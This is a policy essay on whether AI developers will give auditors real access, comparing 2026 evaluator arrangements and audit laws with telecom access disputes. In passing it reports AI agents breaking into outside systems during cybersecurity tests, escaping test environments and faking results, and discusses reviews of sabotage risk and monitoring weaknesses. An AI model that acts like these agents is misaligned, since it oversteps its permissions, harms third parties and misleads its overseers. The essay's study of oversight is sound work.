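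This spending concerns AI regulation in general, so it doesn't show how much anyone would pay to defeat an audit clause. A developer's position can also be hard to determine. OpenAI, for example, endorsed the Illinois audit while its president was funding a campaign against state AI laws.

### What evaluators received in 2026

The best evidence on whether developers cooperate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and assesses the risks they pose. It usually publishes the terms of its access along with its findings. Those terms used to be narrow. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it cautioned that it had done the work in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

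Anthropic went further in early 2026, giving METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage its work, along with other material, for review (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied a revised version on 3 March, and METR published separate reviews of the original and the revision. METR (2026) did the same in May for a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating AI research. Publishing both reviews let readers see what Anthropic had got wrong the first time, whereas KPMG's final score in its test of Bell Atlantic's ordering systems hid many of that company's early failures.

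A pilot in February and March 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each company provided its most capable internal model, including its raw "chain of thought", the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Each also supplied private information about how it used and monitored AI internally. The companies saw a draft of the final industry-wide report one week before publication but had no right to approve it, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

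Companies could withdraw from the pilot at any point before approving the use of their private information, and METR would not reveal that they had done so. All four named companies stayed to the end, but a fifth could have left without the public knowing. The number of completed voluntary assessments therefore provides very little evidence of how often developers refuse.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Such self-restraint can limit what an evaluator reports even when no company obstructs it. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less need to hold back, but one hoping for a contract the following year, as in Illinois,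 would still feel some of the same pressure.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI had much stronger reasons to be secretive in July 2026, after its AI agents, working on their own during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could and could not see.

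The investigators first arrived on 29 July, 16 days after the end of the period they were examining. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back for two more days in early August after they questioned how it had put together the data. They returned for another two days in mid-August, when OpenAI supplied a fuller set. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They published their report on 26 August. By contrast, in Verizon's first audit under the 1996 Act, the stage between the company's submission and the FCC's final refusal to keep the audit sealed alone took almost ten months.

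OpenAI has cooperated quickly in some respects. When the investigators found gaps, the company provided more data within days. It did not pay METR, but it gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. The investigators had seven questions to answer and could not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its plans for repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public one to 30, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators say they mentioned every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

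Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They admitted that this worry had influenced their editing, but they stood by their conclusions. Their concern is reasonable because, under a voluntary system, the most forthcoming company risks the most embarrassment, and a company can avoid a bad report by refusing access.

According to The Decoder, METR has since also asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

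### When the company doesn't know what it has

Some gaps in evaluators' access come from poor records or faulty searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July, the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. It found and announced three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

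In August, while collecting transcripts to send to METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found no other case as serious.

Anthropic had little to gain from missing the fourth incident and then announcing the mistake, so by far the most likely explanation is an honest error. Bell Atlantic's missing order notices in late 1999 were probably an honest error too. In both cases the company's own figures were wrong, and nobody noticed until an outsider wanted something from the company. A developer that tells an auditor in 2028 that it has handed over every relevant log may believe this and still be wrong.

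OpenAI had a milder version of the problem. Its first dataset was incomplete, and even the final one missed a small part of the agents' activity. The volume of data also caused difficulties that more access would not have solved. The investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

### When access stops

The clearest refusals of 2026 involved Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release by agreement with their developers. In September, Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only the US government would soon review frontier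 models. About two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back a second model and that OpenAI might do the same.

It then emerged that the White House wanted to review new models before the British did, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October the administration had dropped its request that developers not share unreleased models with the institute, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). On 3 December Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, confirmed in a written answer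 to an MP that the testing continued (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*).

This refusal is weak evidence that developers themselves resist testing, because both companies had worked with the institute before and resumed once the US government allowed it. It is less certain whether the government's request also explains Anthropic's first decision, in early September. The episode shows that voluntary access is fragile. The institute had no enforceable right to test, so it lost access for about a month when the US government asked the developers to wait, and pre-release testing can't be made up after a model is released.

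### Redactions that nobody outside can check

Confidentiality is the hardest limit on audit access to judge, because a redaction hides the evidence that would justify it. Confidentiality limits varied across METR's three reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

The October review is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, even though the review was fairly critical. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently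 ruling out misalignment".

The evaluators had also read examples that Anthropic removed from the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold the examples, since a list of monitoring failures could help someone evade the monitors. But withholding them gave the public a more favorable picture than the evaluators had, and readers learned this only because Anthropic let the evaluators mention it.

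Anthropic expanded METR's access in the same month, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff members were receiving nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report on the announcement, adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. This access is close to the parity that entrants sought from the carriers for years, and Anthropic offered it without a legal order.

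Anthropic still had the right to redact non-public information from METR's next assessment, published on 5 November, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep rival developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. METR was allowed to list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

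METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If it has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them would help its competitors and could speed up the whole industry at a time when Anthropic says it wants to slow down. This is a weaker reason to withhold the material from a reader who promises to keep it secret, a point that a British parliamentary committee has made to the company.

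Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's unredacted assessment. The company's head of UK and Ireland declined a week later, in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She confirmed that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings, including that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. She also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

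Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the commercial concern but argued that it did not prevent confidential disclosure to a committee, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. There is a real risk that a committee of politicians would leak the material, but Anthropic could reduce it by offering a supervised reading. If the company also refuses that, its concern about competitors will explain less of its conduct. The FCC at least held the pages that Verizon wanted sealed, but no public body is known to have the material that Anthropic removed.

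### Europe's experience with compulsory access

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already shows how some frontier AI developers behave when the law requires them to give outsiders access. Article 40 gives researchers a right to study the risks that the largest platforms create. Meta, Google and the group that owns X and xAI all run such platforms and also train frontier models. The researchers want data about posts and users, not model weights, but like auditors, they depend on the company's tools and staff to get it.

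The article creates two kinds of access. Qualified researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts, and the platform must provide it "without undue delay". For internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which approves the project and sends the request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it lacks the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative.

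Researchers' access to internal data started very late, and the platforms were not entirely to blame for the delay. The largest platforms had to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act from August 2023, but the detailed rules on vetting researchers took effect only on 29 October 2025. For more than two years, researchers had a right to internal data in principle but no working procedure for using it.

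X came closest to open refusal. Its terms of service prohibited qualified researchers from collecting public data, and the European Commission found that its application process created unnecessary barriers for them. The Commission opened its case in December 2023, announced preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. The fine also covered misleading account verification and a deficient advertising archive. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. The access dispute began in the first months of the Digital Services Act and had by then lasted more than two years, about as long as the first federal pricing rules under the 1996 Act were suspended.

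Researchers sometimes got results from national courts in weeks rather than years. In February 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, won an emergency order for public data from X, 17 days before Germany's election. X contested the order. A year later Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide data on the coming election in Hungary. But the group had to bring a new case for the second election, and campaign data loses much of its value once people have voted.

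Meta and TikTok are harder to judge. Both offer researchers official tools, and TikTok said it had admitted nearly 1,000 research teams. But in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both companies had burdensome application procedures and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law. As with Bell Atlantic's ordering systems, outsiders can't easily tell whether neglect or technical difficulty is to blame. Meta had less of an excuse than a company starting from nothing, because it already owned CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers and journalists relied on. It shut CrowdTangle down in August 2024 and replaced it with a tool that had stricter entry conditions.

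TikTok also objected on confidentiality grounds, saying that easing its safeguards would put the Digital Services Act in direct tension with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. It asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the two. The concern is serious because users have a privacy interest in what researchers collect about them. But the law already limits access to researchers who can protect the data, and privacy can't explain why the data they receive is incomplete.

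Some platforms have made concessions on researchers' access without being fined. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, offered commitments on access during a wider investigation, and the European Commission made them legally binding in June 2025, about 15 months after opening the case.

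## Where does the comparison break down?

The 1996 Act required incumbent carriers to help entrants that competed for their customers, but an auditor doesn't compete with the developer it audits. The theory that a monopolist profits from serving its rivals badly therefore doesn't apply to AI audits, and a developer that resists must have other reasons. Auditors also lack the money and independence that the larger entrants had. Compared with the incumbent carriers, developers are probably less likely to refuse access openly but more likely to end up with a weak audit.

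### What a developer gains and loses

Incumbent carriers lost money by giving access even if they behaved well, because they usually lost retail customers when they filled entrants' orders. A developer loses little from an audit that finds nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take a few weeks to a few months, and that a level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more. For the smallest company that will need an audit in Illinois, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue.

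A good audit report could reassure businesses and government agencies that hesitate to buy AI, and the audit might catch a fault before it causes an expensive incident. In a lawsuit, the report could help show that the company had taken reasonable care. Some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and audits could give them the information they need to price that risk. Brundage and colleagues list these benefits but accept that the market may not provide enough incentive. A developer that sells little to businesses, or has not released a product, would gain much less from a good report.

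A developer's losses from an audit depend on what the auditor finds. If an Illinois audit finds that a developer broke its own safety framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty, so the developer pays for a document the state could use against it. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the Illinois law, but they could cite a published finding in an ordinary negligence case. A bad finding might also persuade the developer to postpone a launch. If it expected a new model to bring in $50 million a month, a two-month delay would cost it $100 million, far more than any Illinois penalty.

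Resistance will probably vary more among AI developers than it did among incumbent carriers. A developer with a well-run safety programme has good reason to cooperate with auditors, but one that has neglected its own safety plan would benefit from stalling. Anthropic's and OpenAI's treatment of evaluators they invited in is weak evidence of how a more careless company would behave. The penalty for skipping a first audit is at most $1 million, about the price of a level 2 audit, so it won't do much to deter such a company.

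### The auditor needs the company's business

Entrants in New York reported missing order notices because each one could mean a lost sale, and regulators learned the scale of the problem from those reports. An auditor loses nothing by leaving a question unasked, and it may lose next year's contract if it asks too many. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer might sue over a report that damaged its sales or share price. Unlike AT&T, a small audit firm probably couldn't afford such a lawsuit.

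Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Both companies' auditors had approved accounts that turned out to be false. These are two of the worst failures on record, so they can't show how often dependence corrupts an audit.

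Some rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that specializes in AI audits would struggle to keep each client below those limits. If it audited only the six companies that signed the White House accord, and each paid the same, each would provide almost 17% of its fees. A large accounting firm has enough other clients to avoid the problem but knows less about AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the Illinois Act leaves open which kind of firm will do the work.

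After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies and can discipline them. If a firm doesn't fix problems with its quality control within 12 months, the board publishes its criticisms. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, propose a similar body for AI and regard the reforms that created the PCAOB as a clear improvement, "in some cases, game-changing". Brundage and colleagues also want such a body but are less impressed with the results so far, because conflicts of interest have persisted and auditors who focus on procedure can miss larger problems.

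Illinois has adopted some of the cheaper safeguards. The lead auditor must sign the report, a requirement that Brundage and colleagues say has improved results in financial auditing. The report must also name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. But no public body will inspect the auditors' work.

An audit can be weak even when the company refuses no requests, because the agreed scope can exclude the difficult questions. Farley and Lansang describe such a case at HireVue, which sells AI software for assessing job applicants. HireVue hired the audit firm ORCAA, which concluded that one HireVue product met the legal standard for non-discrimination. But ORCAA had not examined the models most likely to give biased results, or the data behind the software's recommendations. A non-disclosure agreement covered the full findings, so ORCAA couldn't answer critics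 who said the audit's narrow scope made it misleading.

Financial auditing also suggests why open refusals may be rare. An auditor that can't get enough evidence has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one, which can alarm investors and lenders. Illinois audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards, so an AI auditor might also have to qualify or withhold its opinion. It is less certain that a qualified opinion on a developer's safety plan would deter customers or lenders.

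For these reasons, auditors in Illinois seem more likely to be lenient than to be refused access, and leniency would be harder to detect. The carriers' resistance led to lawsuits and trouble tickets, but a year without disputes over AI audits could mean either that developers had cooperated fully or that auditors had asked for very little.

### Who could act on a complaint

An auditor who did want to complain would have fewer places to go than an entrant had.

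| | 1996 Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write rules on access? | The FCC | No state body |
| Who settles a dispute over access? | The state commission, within nine months of the original request | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| Can the party seeking access sue under the law? | Yes, in federal court after the commission's decision | No |
| Can officials withhold something the company wants? | Yes, permission for a Bell company to sell long-distance service | No |

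New York's existing AI safety law also bars private suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's law leaves civil penalties to the attorney general, although it lets employees sue over retaliation. The European Commission is closer to the FCC, since it can demand access to a model and fine a developer that fails to provide it. An Illinois auditor could still sue for breach of contract, but only if it had persuaded the developer to include access rights in the contract.

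The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency some money and a minor power to fine. Large frontier developers must share the cost of administering the Act. They must also file a yearly statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and the agency can fine them $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or wrong. The agency has no similar power over a developer that withholds records from an auditor.

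Employees may partly make up for the absence of complaining rivals. Illinois protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a developer to the state with reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the Act. An engineer could tell the attorney general that the company had kept important logs from the auditor, even if no outsider knew the logs existed. But employees take a personal risk when they report their employer, even with legal protection, and they would have to judge whether the logs were "reasonably necessary".

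With so little enforcement, a developer that resists in Illinois is more likely to succeed than companies that resisted under the 1996 Act were.

### Secrets that outsiders could copy

An entrant that leased a loop couldn't copy it, but a model's weights are a computer file, and a thief who obtained them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Theft is a real risk, since Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier developers that have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen. This risk gives developers a better reason to restrict access than the carriers usually had, and also a more convincing excuse when they have other motives.

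Several methods can reduce the risk. Auditors can read documents on the company's premises and work on computers that the company monitors. Companies planning a merger often use a "clean team", whose members see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give them an advantage. American regulators already place staff inside nuclear plants and the largest banks.

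Technical methods could go further. A secure enclave, a sealed environment within a processor, can run an auditor's test questions on a developer's model without either side seeing what the other supplied, and release only the agreed results. This protects the auditor too, because the developer can't learn the questions and train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried the approach, but only on small models that customers don't use.

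A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, so it can't later swap in a different model. It could then prove, for example, that the model met a particular privacy standard. These proofs still take too much computation to use widely. The two sides must also decide in advance what the developer will prove, so an auditor who notices something odd halfway through an audit can't use the proof to investigate it.

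Controlled access therefore answers much of the objection about weights, especially in Illinois, where the auditor mainly has to check whether the company followed its own plan and will seldom need a copy of the model. It does much less to address concerns about embarrassing documents, because a developer can stop an auditor from removing the minutes of a meeting, but the auditor may still report what managers decided there.

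Developers may also worry that an auditor will reveal their secrets to a rival. Few specialists are available, so one firm may audit several competitors. Having more clients makes the auditor less dependent on each one, but it also gives each client more reason to limit what the auditor sees.

### Models age faster than telephone lines

Mini estimated that AT&T needed 462 days to get an approved contract with a Bell company and 853 days with GTE, which had no long-distance reward to gain. If an auditor and a developer began a dispute on 1 January 2028, when the Illinois audit duty starts, they would finish on 7 April 2029 if they took as long as AT&T and a Bell company, or on 3 May 2030 if they took as long as AT&T and GTE.

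A copper loop did the same job in 1999 as it had in 1996, so an entrant that waited three years still got something useful. AI models become outdated much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld two new models from British testers, about two weeks apart. If a developer released a major model every three months, about five would come out during the shorter dispute and nine during the longer one. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier AI only while it is no more than a year behind the best, so a disputed model might no longer qualify by the end of even the shorter dispute.

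Mini's figures are too pessimistic as a forecast. They cover everything from AT&T's first request to an approved contract, including prices and technical terms for an entire state. A disagreement over a set of logs should be simpler to settle. When investigators questioned the data they had first received from OpenAI, OpenAI gave them more within days, although it had invited them in and wanted their report.

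Still, a much shorter delay could defeat the purpose of an AI audit. Four months would have been a minor setback for AT&T in 1996, but an auditor who waits four months for test records may receive them after the developer has replaced the model. The developer can release its models whether or not the Illinois auditor has finished, so the delay does not hurt it. If a rule made the launch wait for the auditor, the developer would want the audit to move as fast as possible.

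A delayed audit would still have some value, because the auditor could find out whether managers had followed the company's plan, as long as the records still existed. The Illinois Act requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't mention internal logs.

### Courts give agencies less benefit of the doubt

When the Supreme Court considered the FCC's first list of network elements in 1999, judges were supposed to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court ended that practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. A developer that disputed a federal agency's reading of "reasonably necessary" would therefore start in a stronger position than the carriers did.

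The change may matter less than it seems, because the old approach did not protect the FCC very well. Courts rejected all or much of its first three lists of network elements. The approach helped the agency more on pricing in 2002, when the Supreme Court asked only whether the carriers had shown that the FCC's method was unreasonable. Judges who had to choose the best meaning of "cost" themselves might have decided differently.

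*Loper Bright* interpreted a federal law on federal agencies, so it would apply most directly to the bill now before Congress, which would give the Commerce Department a role in audits. State courts have their own rules for reviewing state agencies. The decision changes very little in Illinois, because no agency there can write rules on access and a court would have to interpret the phrase in any case.

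Farley and Lansang conclude that an audit agency's power now depends "more than ever" on how Congress grants it. Courts can still respect a law that expressly leaves a decision to an agency. The New York bills would do this at state level by directing a state office to set the required level of access. A developer there would then find it harder to argue that the office had exceeded its authority.

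Another telephone case is somewhat encouraging for regulators. The FCC gave internet telephone companies 120 days to connect emergency calls to the right local service. One company, Nuvio, argued that it couldn't do so in time, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the deadline because Congress had made public safety part of the FCC's job and tests had shown that the technology worked. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, thought the FCC could enforce the deadline even if companies couldn't meet it, because the FCC could ban sales of an unsafe service.

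Farley and Lansang think an agency overseeing AI auditors could rely on this reasoning. They are probably right about deadlines and technical requirements, because *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of laws and left courts free to respect an agency's expertise on what is feasible. But the case wouldn't help an agency whose underlying authority was unclear.

### Speech, searches and trade secrets

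The carriers mostly argued that the FCC had misread the Act. AI developers are more likely to bring constitutional claims, as xAI has already done against California's law on training data. xAI's free-speech claim could affect other AI laws, and much depends on which of three tests a court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests.

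| Test | Speech it usually covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content the law dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual statements about a product or service | The statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome |

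Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but usually survive *Zauderer*. In March, the judge who refused to suspend the California law chose a test between the two, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI argued its appeal in the Ninth Circuit on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no published decision ten days later. A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the disclosure rules in the Illinois Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Illinois is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its courts would not have to follow the ruling, though they might find it persuasive.

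Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments. A recent decision on climate reporting broadly fits that advice. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, which both involve more estimation.

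A developer would struggle to argue that giving logs to an auditor in confidence is speech. It would have a better argument against publishing the results, because Illinois makes it post an outsider's criticism on its own website. Farley and Lansang think such a duty would survive a free-speech challenge, and compare audit results to country-of-origin labels. That seems optimistic, because a product's origin is a plain fact, whereas an auditor has to use judgment to decide whether a company has "substantially complied" with a plan for catastrophic risks.

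The duty to publish that plan may be even more vulnerable to legal challenge, since it resembles the climate-risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked. If a court struck down only the publication duties, a developer might still have to write and follow a plan, and the auditor could still check it in private.

The objection about searches looks weak. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable government searches, and a developer could argue that a state-mandated auditor acts for the state. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An Illinois developer chooses its auditor, sets the security rules and faces a penalty only after a court case. The argument would be stronger against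 the unannounced inspections that Brundage and colleagues include in a level 4 audit.

Trade secrets provide a somewhat better claim, because a trade secret can count as property, and the Constitution limits the government's power to take private property without compensation. But the protection has never been absolute. In a 1919 case about corn syrup, the Supreme Court found no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers "fair information of what it is that is being sold". In 1937 it upheld a law that made fertilizer companies print a chemical analysis on each package. Farley and Lansang use both cases to argue that the government can require disclosure about AI systems. They also cite a contrary 2002 case, in which a federal appeals court blocked a law requiring disclosure of cigarette ingredients.

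All three cases concerned disclosure to the public. Disclosure to an auditor bound by confidentiality threatens a secret much less, and an Illinois developer can also redact trade secrets from the published report. The Institute for Law and AI calls similar redaction rights in California's safety law a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of such claims. A developer would have a stronger case if a state forced it to publish the full report, or if an auditor leaked the developer's methods to a competitor.

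A weak constitutional claim would help a developer mainly if a court suspended the audit duty while hearing the case. The carriers soon won such a suspension, but xAI had failed to get one by late November 2026, almost eleven months after California's training-data law took effect.

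## How could an audit access duty be written to withstand delay?

A legislature can't stop a developer from disputing an auditor's request, but it can decide whether the auditor gets the records while the dispute is pending. The FCC settled the same question in favor of access for high-capacity lines in 2005, when it made incumbent carriers supply a line first and challenge the entrant's right to it afterwards. In Illinois, the developer keeps the records until a court orders otherwise, so every dispute delays access.

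### Naming the records

A law can avoid many arguments over what access is "reasonably necessary" by listing the minimum an auditor must get: test results, incident logs, records of release decisions, interviews with the staff responsible, and use of the model. The history of the 1996 Act supports listing these basics, since the right to lease a copper loop stayed fairly secure while courts struck down broader lists of what phone companies had to lease.

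The usual objection to listing what auditors may see is that lists go out of date. A list written in 2023 might well have left out the messages that AI agents send one another, which were important evidence in the Hugging Face investigation. A parity rule stays current longer because it lets auditors see whatever the developer's own safety staff may see, so their access changes along with the company's tools.

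Telephone history shows that such a rule can be adapted to new technology. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate subcommittee that Connecticut extended its telegraph laws to the telephone by adding "or telephone" after each mention of the telegraph, which brought telephone companies under the state's existing duty to treat customers equally. But AT&T then fought for decades against letting customers attach other companies' equipment to its network, until the FCC ruled against it in 1968. Ramzanali wants equal treatment for start-ups that build on AI models, not for auditors, but an audit access duty would be similarly hard to enforce.

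Parity also gives an auditor little access if the developer's own safety staff have little, and a developer could restrict its staff to restrict the auditor. The duty should therefore list the minimum access an auditor must receive, with parity covering anything the list omits. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that parity is practical, at least for a willing company.

Compulsory access to test results could lead developers to run fewer tests or write less down. A law could reduce this risk by specifying which tests a developer must run and record, but the Illinois Act leaves most of that to the developer's own framework.

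### Deadlines and someone to enforce them

The Illinois Act sets no deadline for access. A deadline would have to cover every step. Under the 1996 Act, AT&T and the carriers lost months after arbitration because there was no deadline for turning the arbitrator's ruling into a contract.

The duty also needs a consequence for missed deadlines. The simplest would be to let the auditor treat a withheld test result as a failure to show compliance, much as a state commission could decide a telephone dispute on the best information it had. This would not require a lawsuit, but a developer with very bad results might prefer that finding to disclosing them.

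Short deadlines can produce careless searches. Even without a legal deadline, Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in July 2026, and OpenAI's first dataset for its investigators was incomplete. Someone other than the developer should therefore be able to grant extensions.

A small standing panel of technical experts and lawyers could do this and also settle disputes within days. It would make the duty easier to defend in court. The Supreme Court struck down the Los Angeles hotel rule because owners had no chance of a neutral review. The main difficulty is staffing. New York's AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Illinois could at least fund a panel, because it already charges large developers the cost of administering its Act.

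Developers could fairly object to access during a dispute, because an auditor can't forget a trade secret if the panel later rules for the developer. Limiting the auditor to supervised reading on the developer's premises until the ruling would reduce the harm. The panel could also order a short delay in access to material that would be dangerous if leaked, such as a method for defeating safeguards.

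### Who picks the auditor, and are there enough?

The New York State Senate (2026) bill introduced in May would require auditors to have state accreditation from 2029. They would have to show expertise in corporate compliance and model safety, and an ability to handle conflicts of interest. The state could revoke accreditation and stop an auditor's employees from moving to a developer for a set period.

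Accreditation would exclude unqualified firms, but a developer could still choose the most lenient accredited one. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about losing next year's contract. New York's telephone regulators did something similar when they retained KPMG to test Bell Atlantic. However, officials may choose badly or send a firm that also works for one of the developer's rivals. The developer could have the right to reject one candidate for a stated conflict of interest.

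Either system needs enough auditors. If a yearly audit took five people three months (an invented figure), auditing six developers would take 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 person-months, or seven or eight people working full time for a year. A second New York proposal, the RAISE Act 2.0, would require risk assessments every 90 days, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. If each assessment took as much work as the yearly audit, covering the six developers would take about 30 full-time people.

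Thirty people is not many for an industry of this size, but they would need rare skills, and most people with those skills work for or advise developers. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, supports the proposal's state-licensed examiners. In StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), he says examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, or companies will "run circles around them".

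Governments could do some of the testing themselves. *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the state's research center will check companies' work. Ramzanali wants federal agencies to test every advanced model before release. Public testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but they compete with developers for staff, and testing a model doesn't show whether managers followed their safety plan. A legislature could also start with the compliance audit, part of which ordinary auditors can do, and require deeper technical assessments later.

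### The full report for the regulator

An AI law could let officials read the full report and the auditor's working papers, as regulators could under the 1996 Act, so that they could judge redactions for themselves. Illinois already exempts both from public-records requests, so leaks and theft would be the main remaining risks.

Lawsuits are a more serious worry for developers. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. A developer might have lawyers commission its most sensitive safety reviews, then cite that privilege to withhold them from the auditor.

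Legislators could specify that a company that shows a privileged document to an auditor keeps the privilege against everyone else. They could also specify that test results and logs don't become privileged just because a lawyer asked for them. Federal courts might not follow either rule if a state enacted it, but both rules would give companies less excuse to withhold documents.

### Payments that nobody has to sue for

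Automatic credits worked in telephony because entrants didn't need a new investigation each time. For AI audits, a daily charge for delay would have to exceed what the developer gains from a day's delay. In the earlier example of a launch worth $50 million a month, the developer gains about $1.7 million for each day a bad finding is postponed.

The RAISE Act 2.0 would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. In this example, the first figure is too low and the second is high enough, but both are maximums, so a court or official might impose much less. The proposal was still in the State Senate's Rules Committee in November.

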